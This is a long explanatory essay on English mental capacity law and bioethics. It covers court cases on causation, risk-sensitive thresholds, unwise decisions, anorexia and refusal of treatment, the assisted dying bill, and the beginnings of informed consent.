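The leading case on cause concerns a couple known as PC and NC. PC was 48 and had a mild learning disability, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *PC and NC v. City of York Council* (2013). The remaining facts here come from 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013). In 2006 PC married NC while he was serving 13 years in prison for serious sexual offences against his previous wives, who she believed had framed him. When his release approached, the couple wanted to live together, and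 the council went to court because everyone agreed that he would pose a serious risk to her.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Hedley, accepted that PC could make every other decision in the case, including the decision to marry. But he found that she could not understand or weigh the risk from NC, and so could not decide whether to live with him. He said this inability "significantly relates" to her learning disability, but accepted that impatience to be with her husband also played a part.

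The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in 2013. Section 2 requires the inability to be "because of" the impairment, and Lord Justice McFarlane held that looser phrases weaken that link. Neither Hedley nor the evidence had explained why a disability that left PC able to marry NC made her unable to decide to live with him. Lord Justice Lewison reasoned that if she had capacity to promise to live with her husband, she had capacity to keep the promise. The judges were plainly worried about her, but Lewison wrote that they must leave her free to decide and "hope that everything turns out well in the end".

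McFarlane also explained why a judge should consider the impairment last. A judge who starts with it may treat it as a formality, then find that the person decides badly and assume that the two are connected. CT's judge made a similar mistake when he let CT's impairments determine whether CT could weigh the information. The impairment must make the person unable to decide, not merely make the decision harder.

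Section 2 requires an impairment, but MacDonald held that it does not require a formal diagnosis, and that insisting on one would distract courts from the question of cause. R's doctors found her presentation "baffling" and had not reached a formal diagnosis. MacDonald accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that R probably had a learning disability that stopped her retaining the information for long enough.

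Tony was born deaf and with cerebral palsy, and went to schools for hearing children, where he never met deaf children his own age. His intelligence score was too high for a diagnosis of learning disability. The psychologist originally attributed his poor understanding to a lack of education and experience rather than a physical impairment of the brain, which raised doubts about whether section 2 applied. In court she agreed that years of childhood deprivation had left him with a "functional learning disability", and Gollop found that this was an impairment in the functioning of his mind.

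The decision is humane, and it allowed Tony to move to a home that accepted only people with learning disabilities. But it makes the boundary of section 2 less clear. The impairment requirement is meant to keep people who merely reason badly outside the Act, and many people reason badly because of poor schooling. Tony differs from most of them because his deprivation was extreme and had stunted his development before he was 18. By the end of the hearing both sides agreed he lacked capacity, so nobody was arguing for a narrower reading.

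### What the psychiatrist did not ask BW

In *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor (Capacity Decisions; Reasons)*, Mrs Justice Lieven (2026) considered two decisions by the autistic woman whose assessment omitted the likely loss of her placement. One was whether to accept injections of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that seemed to reduce her aggression. The other was whether staff could share information with her adoptive sister, AW.

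Dr Sheehan, the psychiatrist, interviewed BW in December 2025, and BW wrote down her answers. She wrote that without the drug she got angry and sometimes hit people. That could lead to arrest and to "prison or mental hospital", which she called "horrible". She agreed that medication made this less likely. But the drug had stopped her periods, and she wanted to have a child. Sheehan concluded that BW could weigh the drug's benefits against its drawbacks.

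Senior Judge Hilder disagreed in January 2026. Staff at BW's accommodation had made clear that she would have to leave if she was aggressive towards them again, and Sheehan had not asked BW about this. Camden Council appealed, arguing that BW could decide for herself, while the Official Solicitor, acting for BW, argued that she could not. The council objected that the question about her accommodation was too specific and was not in Sheehan's instructions.

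Lieven dismissed the appeal in June. She held that an expert must work out the foreseeable consequences for himself, and that this one was obvious and direct. It was also grave, because BW had already been homeless, imprisoned and detained in hospital. Sheehan also had not discussed with her that she would probably be unable to keep or care for a baby, although he gave great weight to her wish for one. None of this seems to exceed the ordinary-adult benchmark. A tenant who knew she would lose her home after one more outburst would normally think about that before giving up a drug that kept her calm.

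Similarly, Sheehan's assessment of the other decision had not explored what losing AW's help would mean. AW had fought for years to get her sister proper care, and she could no longer do this effectively if staff told her nothing. The court had already accepted that BW could not make decisions about her own care.

These omissions gave good reason to doubt Sheehan's opinion that BW had capacity, but they do not show that she would have failed to understand the missing facts if he had explained them. Hilder also relied on earlier assessments and on evidence from carers, a social worker and AW, which Lieven held she was entitled to do. But Lieven's judgment does not describe anyone telling BW that she might lose her placement and finding that she could not understand this. BW had already named prison and hospital as possible results of stopping the drug, and either would have meant leaving her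 accommodation.

The obvious remedy was to go back and ask her, but her doctors thought she needed her next injection very soon. After Hilder declared that the medication was in her best interests, BW agreed to take it, and nobody had to force her.

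## How demanding the test should be, and whether the stakes should matter

BW understood a good deal about what might happen if she stopped her injections, but the dispute was about whether she understood enough. Although ability comes in degrees, the legal answer has to be yes or no because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains, nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision. The law therefore has to draw a line, and a small difference in ability near that line can determine whether someone keeps the right to decide.

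How demanding the test is affects many people. *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of tests of capacity to make medical decisions. It found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment and 44% of nursing home residents.

The test for capacity cannot be very demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any acceptable account of capacity must let most ordinary adults pass most of the time, because society already leaves them free to make most choices, including harmful ones. The standard is a threshold, so everyone above a set level of ability has the full right to decide, even if others are much more able. This does not settle whether the level should be the same for every decision.

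### One line or several

On the fixed-threshold view, a decision does not require more ability just because it is more dangerous. On the risk-sensitive view, a patient choosing between a mild painkiller and a stronger one that may cause nausea needs only modest understanding, while a patient refusing an operation that would save her life needs much more because her decision is more dangerous.

The risk-sensitive view spread in the United States in the 1980s. In 1982 a presidential commission on medical ethics wrote that when a decision has only minor consequences, doctors may require less ability and check less carefully whether the patient has it. Buchanan and Brock (1986), two academics who had worked on the commission's report, argued in *Deciding for Others* that the standard should depend partly on how much the patient's choice would harm or benefit her. English judges took a similar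 view before the MCA. Shipsides and colleagues quote Lord Donaldson in a 1992 case: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

Buchanan and Brock thought that a test of capacity must balance respect for people's choices against concern for their welfare. They saw little reason to interfere with a bad choice unless it would do serious damage. If the choice could kill the patient, wrongly finding her competent would do far more harm, so they would accept a greater risk of overruling someone competent.

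### What happens when the line moves

Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, illustrate the choice between a fixed and a variable threshold with a scale of decision-making ability. A patient in a coma scores 0, and a patient with perfect abilities scores 100. Capacity is easy to judge near either end but uncertain in the middle. Kim and Berens put the fixed threshold at the midpoint because a fixed threshold has to be neutral about risk. A variable threshold is lower for safe decisions and higher for dangerous ones.

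Suppose that the uncertain zone runs from 40 to 59 and contains 400 patients, 100 in each band of five points. An infallible judge would find 20 competent patients in the lowest band, then 40, 60 and 80 in the bands above it. The assessors are not infallible and have only the scores. These invented figures give the following mistakes:

| Lowest score that passes | Competent patients wrongly overruled | Incompetent patients wrongly left to decide |
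|---|---|---|
| 45 (low-risk decisions) | 20 | 120 |
| 50 (fixed threshold) | 60 | 60 |
| 55 (high-risk decisions) | 120 | 20 |

Raising the line from 50 to 55 protects 40 more incompetent patients but overrules 60 more competent ones. If the aim is to minimise total harm, this is worth doing only when wrongly leaving a patient to decide does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly overruling one. Lowering the line from 50 to 45 lets 40 more competent patients decide but leaves 60 more incompetent ones to decide, so it is worth doing only when wrongly leaving a patient to decide does less than two-thirds as much harm as wrongly overruling one.

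Now suppose that each patient makes nine low-risk decisions and one high-risk decision, with the same score each time. The fixed threshold makes 1,200 mistakes, overruling competent patients 600 times and letting incompetent patients decide 600 times. The variable threshold makes 1,400, overruling competent patients 300 times and letting incompetent patients decide 1,100 times. But only 20 of the variable threshold's mistakes let an incompetent patient make a high-risk decision, compared with 60 of the fixed threshold's. Kim and Berens also point out that, because low-risk decisions are much more common, a fixed threshold overrules more competent people and a variable one lets more incompetent people decide.

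This calculation supports a more demanding test for dangerous decisions only if danger worsens one kind of mistake more than the other. Often it worsens both. If the 83-year-old widow lacks capacity and stays at home, she may fall on the stairs and die. If she has capacity and her son moves her anyway, she loses her home and garden, probably for good. When both harms grow in proportion, how demanding the test should be does not change.

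### Competent to say yes but not to say no

Shipsides and colleagues imagine a patient, E, whose doctors recommend a low-risk treatment for a high-risk condition. Refusing is therefore riskier for E than agreeing. If riskier choices require greater decision-making ability, E may be competent to accept the treatment but not to refuse it.

The bioethicist Mark Wicclair found this odd, because E has to understand and weigh the same two outcomes whichever one he chooses. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, likewise tied competence to a kind of decision rather than to a particular answer. There is also a practical difficulty, because doctors who will accept only "yes" from E are not really asking him to decide.

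Buchanan and Brock accepted that a patient might be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Brock later argued that the two choices involve different reasoning because they lead to different outcomes. This reply seems weak, because a patient has to think about both options before choosing one, and an assessor would not know which standard to apply until the patient had chosen.

Wilks (1997), in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, denied that Wicclair had found a real problem. He treated mental competence as one kind of competence among others, and argued from analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a student cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. A failure at breakfast means scrambled eggs, but a failure in an entrance test could keep her out of chef school. Her skill is the same in both cases, but it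 may be fair to require a lower chance of failure when the consequences are worse.

The analogy shows that it can be sensible to require more ability when more is at stake, but not that the cook is any less able to make an omelette on the day of the test. The Encyclopedia accepts that the higher requirement seems to be about protection rather than ability. Replying to Wilks in *Continuing the Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, Cale (1999) allowed that risk might be a reason to assess someone more carefully, but not a reason to raise the standard.

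Defenders of risk-sensitivity can avoid the problem by setting a single standard for the whole decision, based on its worst foreseeable outcome. E would then have the capacity both to accept and to refuse the treatment, or to do neither. If he did not meet the standard, his doctors could still treat him in his best interests, but they could not count his agreement as valid consent while disregarding his refusal.

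Another option is to let risk affect the evidence required instead of the ability required. Graber (2021), in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone*, calls asymmetrical capacity incoherent, but thinks that risk-related standards can follow from the presumption of capacity and the standard of a reasonable person. On this account, a dangerous refusal can be a reason to seek better evidence of E's capacity without changing how much he must be able to understand.

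### Who decides what counts as harm

The American legal scholar Elyn Saks objected that a risk-sensitive test requires someone to judge how harmful each outcome would be, and people disagree about that because they value different things. The widow's son thinks the worst outcome is a broken hip, while the widow thinks it is living in a care home. She would need more ability to choose staying at home than leaving if the test used his ranking, and less if it used hers. Saks later accepted some sensitivity to risk for "extremely consequential" decisions, but still objected to letting assessors judge whether a decision was good.

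Critics also see risk-sensitivity as a disguised form of hard paternalism. If doctors may raise the standard until a patient who makes a dangerous refusal fails it, the rule against overriding competent people does not constrain them, because everyone they override will count as incompetent.

The usual reply is that capacity tests were always partly about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if free choice were all that mattered, nobody would assess capacity, and doctors would follow any choice a patient could express. A standard that varies with the stakes can also give people more freedom, because it lets someone with advanced dementia choose her lunch even if she cannot choose between operations. Roberts (2018), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, defends risk-sensitive competence as a protection for people's ability to live by their own values.

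That is a good defence of having a test and of setting a low bar for small decisions, but it does not answer Saks's question about whose view of harm should set the high bar. Even assessors who share the patient's values may disagree about how likely the harm is, and if the bar depends on risk, those who foresee more harm will set it higher.

Something like this may have happened in a case from *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions. A woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing wanted to decide what she ate. One assessor found that she lacked capacity. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a different assessor, a psychiatrist, found that she had capacity. The change of assessor means that the new estimate of risk may not fully explain the second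 finding, but several psychiatrists in the study described raising the threshold for capacity as the risk rose.

A forecast about food should not change how well a woman can reason, though it may change what she needs to understand. If it also changes how well the test requires her to reason, her right to decide depends partly on how much danger the assessor can see. That brings a risk-sensitive test closer to a relative standard, which makes a person's rights depend on the gap between her and a more capable decision-maker.

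### Where risk enters the Mental Capacity Act

Shipsides and colleagues argue that under the MCA, neither the ability required nor the standard of proof rises with the risk. In 1993 the Law Commission doubted that a person could have "greater capacity", as opposed to an ability to understand more information, but it thought courts should want stronger proof when the consequences were graver. In a 2008 child protection case, however, the House of Lords held that there is only one civil standard of proof, and the Court of Protection has followed that ruling.

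On their reading, risk affects capacity mainly by changing what information is relevant to the decision. They imagine two people, A and B, who have identical head injuries and want to make a speculative investment. A would invest a tiny part of his savings, and B nearly all of his. B, unlike A, has to understand that he could lose the money he will need for his future care. B may therefore lack capacity where A has it, although the legal test is the same for both. Lord Stephens's remark in *JB* about grave consequences fits this reading if it means that the person must understand more information, not that he must understand it better.

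This approach also avoids the accept-but-not-refuse problem, because E needs the same information whether he wants to accept or refuse.

But a dangerous choice can be simple. "Without this blood transfusion you will die" is easier to understand than many pension schemes. The MCA's approach gives little extra protection when a fatal choice is simple, which is where supporters of a sliding scale most want it.

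Risk can still affect how much effort assessors put in. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a patient with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors accepted his refusals without questioning his capacity. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life. Shipsides and colleagues conclude that professionals should devote more time and expertise to an assessment when more is at stake. Assessors could visit the widow a second time or seek an expert's opinion, but they would not expect her to reason any better than someone facing a safer choice.

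### Grading capacity or giving it up

Some philosophers think the problem lies in the concept of capacity itself. In 2022, Mark Navin and colleagues proposed dividing it into three kinds. They argued that the standard account, which they called comparative capacity, overlooks some patients who should be able to refuse treatment, so they added one kind based on the burdens of treatment and another based on the patient's goals. A man who cannot compare three chemotherapy options might still know that he could not bear another month in hospital. Fogal and Schwan sympathise with this proposal but call it conservative, because each kind of capacity is still something a patient either has or lacks.

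Fogal and Schwan would abandon capacity as a guide to medical ethics. They describe two patients, Hansel and Gretel, each with an infected toe that doctors want to amputate. Both are somewhat paranoid, distrust the doctors and refuse. The two patients have the same abilities and face equally complex choices. Without the operation, Hansel's next infection will almost certainly kill him because of his other illnesses, while Gretel's would be treatable. Fogal and Schwan think that the doctors should overrule Hansel but not Gretel.

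A fixed threshold must give the same result for Hansel and Gretel, while a risk-sensitive one can give different results, but only by classing Hansel as lacking capacity and Gretel as having it, although his refusal is as much his own as hers is. In Fogal and Schwan's view, this hides the real reason for operating on Hansel, which is that saving his life matters more than respecting a partly impaired refusal. They think doctors who act paternalistically should admit it.

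They would replace capacity with a validated measure of the degree to which a decision is autonomous. Doctors would weigh the result openly against the patient's welfare, her values and fairness. Above some level, which most adults could reach, the patient's decision would be final whatever the stakes.

Fogal and Schwan's criticism is persuasive where assessors do raise the standard to get a safer result. But their remedy would still produce a yes-or-no answer and have a threshold at the top. Below that threshold, doctors would have open permission to override people, provided they gave honest reasons. A patient would find it harder to challenge a judgement that her life outweighed her autonomy than a finding that she did not understand the risks, which she can rebut by showing that she did. Fogal and Schwan do not say how the law should change.

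### The assisted dying bill

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill raised the question of whether the MCA's test suits an irreversible decision. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for help to end their lives, with the approval of two doctors and an expert panel. The Commons passed it in 2025 by 23 votes, but opponents in the Lords stopped it becoming law. Lauren Edwards MP reintroduced an almost identical bill, and the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*. Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, thinks the debate is far from over.

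The case for using the MCA's test is that it already governs choices that end in death, such as refusing a ventilator or stopping dialysis. It would be odd to trust a patient's judgement in those cases but demand a different kind when she asks for help to die.

When a patient refuses treatment, the presumption of capacity protects her from people who want to treat her without her consent. If she asked for lethal drugs, it would instead help to authorise someone else to supply them. The rule on unwise decisions is less of a problem, because it would not stop a doctor from asking whether depression had affected her ability to weigh her options. Even so, Pylas reported that medical colleges, including the Royal College of Psychiatrists, saw "too many unanswered questions" about safeguarding people with mental illness.

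According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, capacity is the central requirement wherever assisted dying is legal, and most jurisdictions presume that adults have it. The review also finds some agreement that graver and more lasting interventions call for stricter preconditions. These can add scrutiny, such as a second doctor and a panel, without requiring the patient to reason any better. Parliament could also keep the MCA's functional test but drop the presumption for assisted dying, so that doctors had to be satisfied that the patient had capacity. That would prevent some deaths that patients without capacity had not truly chosen, but it would also turn away some competent patients whose capacity was hard to prove. With less than six months to live, they might not get another chance to prove it.

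## Unwise choices: errors of reasoning and differences of value

The assisted dying bill would have left doctors to judge whether a patient's wish to die came from depression or from her own view of what made life worth living. Assessors face a similar difficulty whenever someone refuses what nearly everyone else would accept. Under section 1(4) of the MCA, they may not treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely" because the decision is unwise. The Act does not define "unwise", and it leaves assessors to work out what else they would need to find that someone lacks capacity.

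### What "merely" leaves open

Ministers wanted disabled people to be as free as everyone else to make unwise decisions. *From Best Interests to Better Interests* (2021), a study of the parliamentary debates and later judgments, quotes Baroness Ashton inviting members of the House of Lords to stand up if they had never made an unwise decision. Lord Brennan proposed an exception for decisions that a doctor or court considered "wholly irrational", but Parliament did not accept it.

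The law is less clear on how far an assessor may consider the choice itself. MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, wrote that the outcome of a decision is not relevant to capacity. Taken literally, that would stop an assessor from considering that a choice contradicts everything the person says she wants. He also wrote, more cautiously, that a fatal refusal of treatment is not "of itself evidence" of incapacity, which better fits the statute's word "merely". A choice can count as evidence when it conflicts with something else about the person, such as the facts she accepts or the aims she has described.

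Herissone-Kelly (2010), in *Capacity and Consent in England and Wales*, reports an argument by the philosopher Tim Thornton that supports Denzil Lush's worry about repeated unwise decisions. Thornton holds that the ability to weigh information is an ability to usually make the right decision based on it. Similarly, a person who can add may get an occasional sum wrong, but not nearly every one. But sums have agreed answers, whereas a person with unusual values will repeatedly seem wrong to people who do not share them.

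### Four ways to look unwise

The 83-year-old widow's refusal to leave her house could have at least four explanations.

She may have a false belief, for example that she has never fallen. *Unreasonable reasons* (Banner, 2012) describes a woman who refused an emergency caesarean because she denied that she was pregnant. Another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two adult children. A false belief matters only if it affects the decision. In a 1994 case, a man with schizophrenia believed he was a world-famous doctor, but the court let him refuse an amputation for gangrene because his delusion had not impaired that choice. A patient who simply disbelieves her doctors is harder to classify.

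The widow may instead fail to connect means to ends. Suppose she most fears lying on the floor all night and knows that an alarm pendant would bring help, but leaves it in a drawer. Culver and Gert describe a depressed man who wants to live and be cured. He accepts that electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) has at least a 60 to 70% chance of curing him and that his untreated depression carries a 20 to 30% risk of death. He still refuses ECT because he dreads it, though he calls this fear stupid. His refusal conflicts with his own ranking of his values, so others can see the problem without ranking them for him. Ordinary people also act against their own aims, though usually with less at stake.

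Or she may have made no mistake but hold unusual values. She may know all the risks and prefer a short life with her garden to a longer one without it.

Finally, an illness may have produced the value. Suppose the widow loved her life until the autumn, then became severely depressed, and now says she does not care whether she falls. She understands the danger, and her refusal is consistent with what she now wants.

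An assessor can check whether a person's beliefs fit the facts and whether their plan serves their own aims. But an unusual value may look the same in an interview whether or not illness produced it. To tell the difference, the assessor has to know how the person came to hold it.

### The woman who refused dialysis

In September 2015 a woman of about 50, known as C, took an overdose that damaged her liver and kidneys. She needed four hours of dialysis three times a week. One of her doctors estimated an 85 to 95% chance that her kidneys would recover, though that chance was falling as the weeks passed. Without dialysis she would probably die within ten days. She had agreed to treatment for several weeks, with some refusals, but in November she refused to continue. King's College Hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that she lacked capacity.

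C's daughters said she had always lived for her looks, men and possessions. That year she had been treated for breast cancer and had lost her relationship, her business and her home. She did not want to be old or poor, and thought she would never regain what she called her "sparkle". She also had reasons more people would share, including pain, exhaustion and the fear of needing dialysis for life.

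Two psychiatrists thought that C could not use or weigh her good prognosis because she insisted she would not recover. On 10 November she told one of them that there was only "a tiny sliver of hope". On the same day she told a third psychiatrist, "I know that I could get better", and said that she did not want to. She may have had a false belief if she meant the first remark, but if she meant the second, she knew the facts and had unusual values. The evidence for the second remark was imperfect, since C had taken an opiate painkiller about two hours earlier and the third psychiatrist's report was poor, but nobody disputed that she had said it. One of her daughters explained that C answered professionals differently depending on whether she thought they were on her side.

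MacDonald decided that the hospital had not proved its case. The medical records showed that doctors had often told C her prognosis was uncertain, so her pessimism was less unreasonable than it first appeared. She had also acknowledged at other times that she might recover. He held that once a person has taken a fact into account, she may give it whatever weight she likes, including none. He was concerned that one psychiatrist had set the test too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position".

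A person who gives a fact no weight will make the same decision as if she were unable to weigh it, so the decision alone cannot show whether she was able to. The most useful evidence came from a representative of the Official Solicitor, who asked C whether she would still refuse if she knew she was going to get better, and C said she would. If someone would make the same choice after a false belief was corrected, the belief is probably not the reason for the choice, although her answer to a hypothetical question may not match what she would actually do.

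The psychiatrists also suspected that illness had shaped C's refusal. One diagnosed a histrionic personality disorder and another a narcissistic one, while the third hesitated to make a diagnosis in someone so ill. MacDonald did not have to decide whether a disorder was the cause, but said he would have found it difficult to distinguish a disorder from the thinking of a "strong willed, stubborn individual". C's daughters thought the refusal was entirely in character. Lush might have treated C's history of reckless choices as a reason to doubt her capacity, but here it counted in favour of it, because it suggested that the values behind her refusal were her own.

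MacDonald stressed that the doctors could still try to persuade C. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), C died before he handed down his written judgment. The barristers admired the judgment but doubted one point of law, that a challenger must prove a person unable both to use and to weigh information. They thought proving either inability was enough, though this would not have changed the result.

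### Values that come from an illness

Nobody could show that C's values came from a disorder. In anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder that involves an intense fear of gaining weight, the values that lead a person to refuse food can be part of the illness.

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and their colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia and gave them a standard test of competence. They concluded that the illness can compromise competence in ways the usual legal tests miss, because it can change what a patient values. Banner quotes their finding that some patients refuse treatment without wishing to die, because of "the relative unimportance of death and disability as compared to anorexia nervosa". *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* adds that patients may come to see the disorder as part of their identity.

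Some writers call such values pathological and think they can undermine capacity. But it is hard to say what makes a value pathological. Its content alone cannot, because a hunger striker may also put something above survival. *The ability to value* objects that clinicians should not decide which values are correct, and proposes testing a patient's ability to value instead. Being caused by an illness does not make a value pathological either. A man who nearly dies of cancer may stop caring about his career, and nobody thinks he has lost capacity.

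A patient's later view may help to show whether her refusal was her own. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010), an interview study of 29 young women, cites earlier research suggesting that patients can change their minds about compulsion in retrospect. If a woman recovers and says that the illness had been choosing for her, that is some reason to think the refusal was not hers. But her doctors could not have had that evidence when they needed it, treatment itself may have changed her views, and there is no later view from patients who died.

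Her earlier life may not help an assessor much either. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* describes a study of 70 women with anorexia who were, on average, 27 years old and had been ill for nearly nine years. Many of them would have had little adult life before the illness to use as a comparison. Clinicians judged that 46 of the 70 had full capacity, so a diagnosis of anorexia does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.

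*Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* discusses three Court of Protection cases about women with anorexia. The judges found that all three women lacked capacity. In one case, Mr Justice Jackson said that for E, the compulsion to keep out calories had become "the card that trumps all others". These cases were probably among the most severe, so they are weak evidence about other patients.

Participants in the studies by Tan and her colleagues reported great difficulty in eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to. According to *Problems of Control*, English judges have often relied on this loss of control. It is the firmest ground for finding incapacity in anorexia, because a woman who wants to eat but cannot make herself do it is failing by her own standards, and an assessor can say so without criticising her values.

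The ground is weaker when she does not want to eat. Jackson's phrase could equally describe a devout woman who refuses a blood transfusion because her faith matters more to her than her life. The fear of weight gain and the faith each outweigh everything else, so a judge needs some other evidence to call the first a compulsion and the second a conviction.

Without such evidence, the reasoning becomes circular. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes an observer at a hearing about a woman called Pam. The observer thought Pam put her case eloquently, and wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever be found to have capacity to decide about treatment. According to the article, anorexia can severely distort thinking about food and weight while leaving other thinking relatively intact. Eloquence is therefore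 not conclusive, but it remains unclear what Pam could have said to show that she had capacity. Banner describes a 1995 case in which a woman with depression and a personality disorder refused to eat. Her "acute self-analysis" increased the judge's doubts about whether she had made a true choice.

### The case for overruling competent people openly

Culver and Gert thought that doctors should not have to call such patients incompetent in order to treat them. On their definition, a patient is competent if she adequately understands the relevant information and appreciates how it applies to her. They argued that a patient's incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify overruling her refusal.

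Culver and Gert showed why it is not necessary with the case of a severely depressed man who refuses ECT, food and fluids because he wants to die. He knows that his illness is probably reversible and that he once enjoyed life. If his mood lifts slightly and he agrees to treatment, his doctors will go ahead without questioning his competence. If his mood then drops and he refuses again, they will overrule him, although his understanding has not changed. Culver and Gert concluded that the doctors are really objecting to his decision.

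Incompetence alone does not justify overruling a refusal either, because a patient who does not understand a treatment may still make a rational, or only mildly irrational, choice in refusing it. In their view, someone acting for her should overrule the refusal only if she clearly refused because she did not understand, and if she would prefer the results of being treated.

They called a decision irrational if the person has no adequate reason for it and knows, or should know, that it will cause her death, pain, disability, or a loss of freedom or pleasure, or increase her risk of these. To avoid imposing one ranking of harms on everyone, they accepted any reason that a significant group of competent people regard as adequate. Even when a decision was irrational, they would let doctors use force only to prevent death or serious and permanent injury.

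Buchanan and Brock conceded that in ordinary speech "competent" describes a person, not a decision. But they warned that Culver and Gert's proposal would abolish the rule that competent patients decide for themselves, and that doctors would abuse the new power by calling unusual values irrational. Culver and Gert replied that clinicians and courts could learn to use a defined term, and that the existing system was also open to abuse. They cited a 1986 New York ruling that approved a list of factors including "interfering pathologic motivational pressure", which a doctor could allege in nearly any patient who refused medication.

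One could also reply that the depressed man does lack capacity under a test like the MCA's, because depression stops him from giving recovery any real consideration. That may be true of many depressed patients. But Culver and Gert asked, much as Pam's observer did, what this man could do to demonstrate competence while still refusing. If the answer is nothing, his doctors are judging his decision, even if they call it an assessment of his capacity.

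C's case exposes a weakness in Culver and Gert's proposal. Many competent people would consider months of painful treatment with an uncertain outcome an adequate reason to refuse dialysis. Far fewer would accept the fear of growing old as a reason. If that had been C's only reason, their test might have allowed her doctors to treat her by force. The test protects an unusual value if enough other people share it, but people whose values nobody shares need section 1(4) most.

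### How judges treat unwisdom

English judges do not claim a power to overrule competent patients for their own good. But according to *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, the wisdom of a decision becomes relevant again once a judge finds that someone lacks capacity. Lord Justice Lewison was willing to leave PC free to live with her dangerous husband. In an earlier case, however, he had said that a "consciously unwise decision" would rarely if ever be in the best interests of a person without capacity, even if that person would have made it herself.

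The study identifies several ways judges set aside a person's own values. They may require financial decisions to make economic sense. They may prioritise physical welfare, as when a judge in 2019 approved a planned caesarean for a woman who had consistently wanted a vaginal birth. She gave birth vaginally before he finalised his judgment. Judges may also treat preserving life as the default if the person's wishes are inconsistent or not formally recorded. They have paid more attention to people's own wishes since a 2013 Supreme Court decision, though the study finds the change incomplete.

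A judge can set aside a person's wishes after finding that they lack capacity, so anyone who wants to protect that person has a motive to conclude that they lack it. Mr Justice Baker warned in 2011 that everyone involved, including the judge, may feel drawn towards the more protective outcome and so fail to assess capacity objectively.

The study's conclusion that the rule on unwise decisions and the best interests rule are irreconcilable seems too strong. Few people see a contradiction in letting a man gamble with his own savings while forbidding his trustee to gamble with them for him. The study is more convincing when it argues that judges' views about good reasoning affect both whom they allow to decide for themselves and what they decide for everyone else. It analyses selected judgments, so it does not establish how often this happens.

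### Whether "use or weigh" can be neutral

Banner argues that "use or weigh" does not describe a purely mental operation that judges could observe. If it did, they could keep their values out of capacity findings. She imagines telling a man at a crossing that a lorry is coming through the red lights. He understands, then steps in front of it. She cannot see into his mind, but she would judge that he had failed to use the warning, because someone who wants to live ought to respond to it differently.

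Banner argues that an assessor has to judge whether a patient's way of deciding could reasonably follow from the information. She does not mean that patients ought to reach the decision their clinician prefers. The judgement may concern emotions as well as beliefs and values. She gives the example of a woman with chronic depression who can discuss an operation for an ovarian tumour perfectly well but does not care whether she lives.

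One way to avoid such judgements would be to ask only whether a decision is consistent with the patient's own beliefs and values. Banner replies that some patients with anorexia pass that test. Anyone who thinks they lack capacity must be relying on something more than consistency. False beliefs raise a similar problem. Hass argues in *Reasonableness in Capacity Law* that the law has no principled standard for deciding when a bizarre belief is unreasonable enough to count as evidence of incapacity.

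The problem is central to the capacity test. *Taking capacity seriously* examined ten years of disputes in the Court of Protection and found that an inability to retain information or to communicate never decided a case. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* classified the reasons for capacity findings in court judgments. Of the passages linked to "use or weigh", 45% concerned whether the person appreciated the information, 32% reasoning, and only 8% whether the person valued or cared about something.

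Courts therefore seldom give a person's values as the explicit reason. But a judge who finds that a woman does not appreciate her danger may partly mean that she does not mind it enough. In one of the anorexia cases, the judge described the patient's "inappropriate indifference to matters of life and death", which is hard to read as a neutral description of her reasoning. *Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proposes clearer distinctions between the grounds under "use or weigh". If judges adopted them, a patient could at least see which failing she had to answer.

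Careful questions can often distinguish errors of reasoning from differences of value. The social worker can correct the widow's mistakes about her falls and see whether she changes her mind. She can also ask the widow what she most wants to avoid and whether staying at home would avoid it, and ask the family how long the widow has felt this way. If the widow has become depressed and the decision can wait, treating the depression may show whether her indifference was a symptom. These steps will not settle the case of a woman who knows the facts, reasons consistently and is committed to a value she acquired when she became ill years ago. A judge who overrides her has to decide that the value is not truly hers, and should give reasons beyond her diagnosis.

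## Informed consent and the patient who disbelieves the experts

A patient may weigh the facts by her own values, but she usually gets those facts from a doctor who knows far more about her illness than she does. Judges have had to decide how much the doctor must tell her before she agrees to treatment or refuses it, and what follows if she does not believe what the doctor says.

### From permission to information

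Accounts of informed consent often begin with Mary Schloendorff, who sued a charitable hospital in New York because a surgeon had operated on her without her consent. In *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every mentally sound adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He added that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. Schloendorff still lost, because the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for what its surgeons did.

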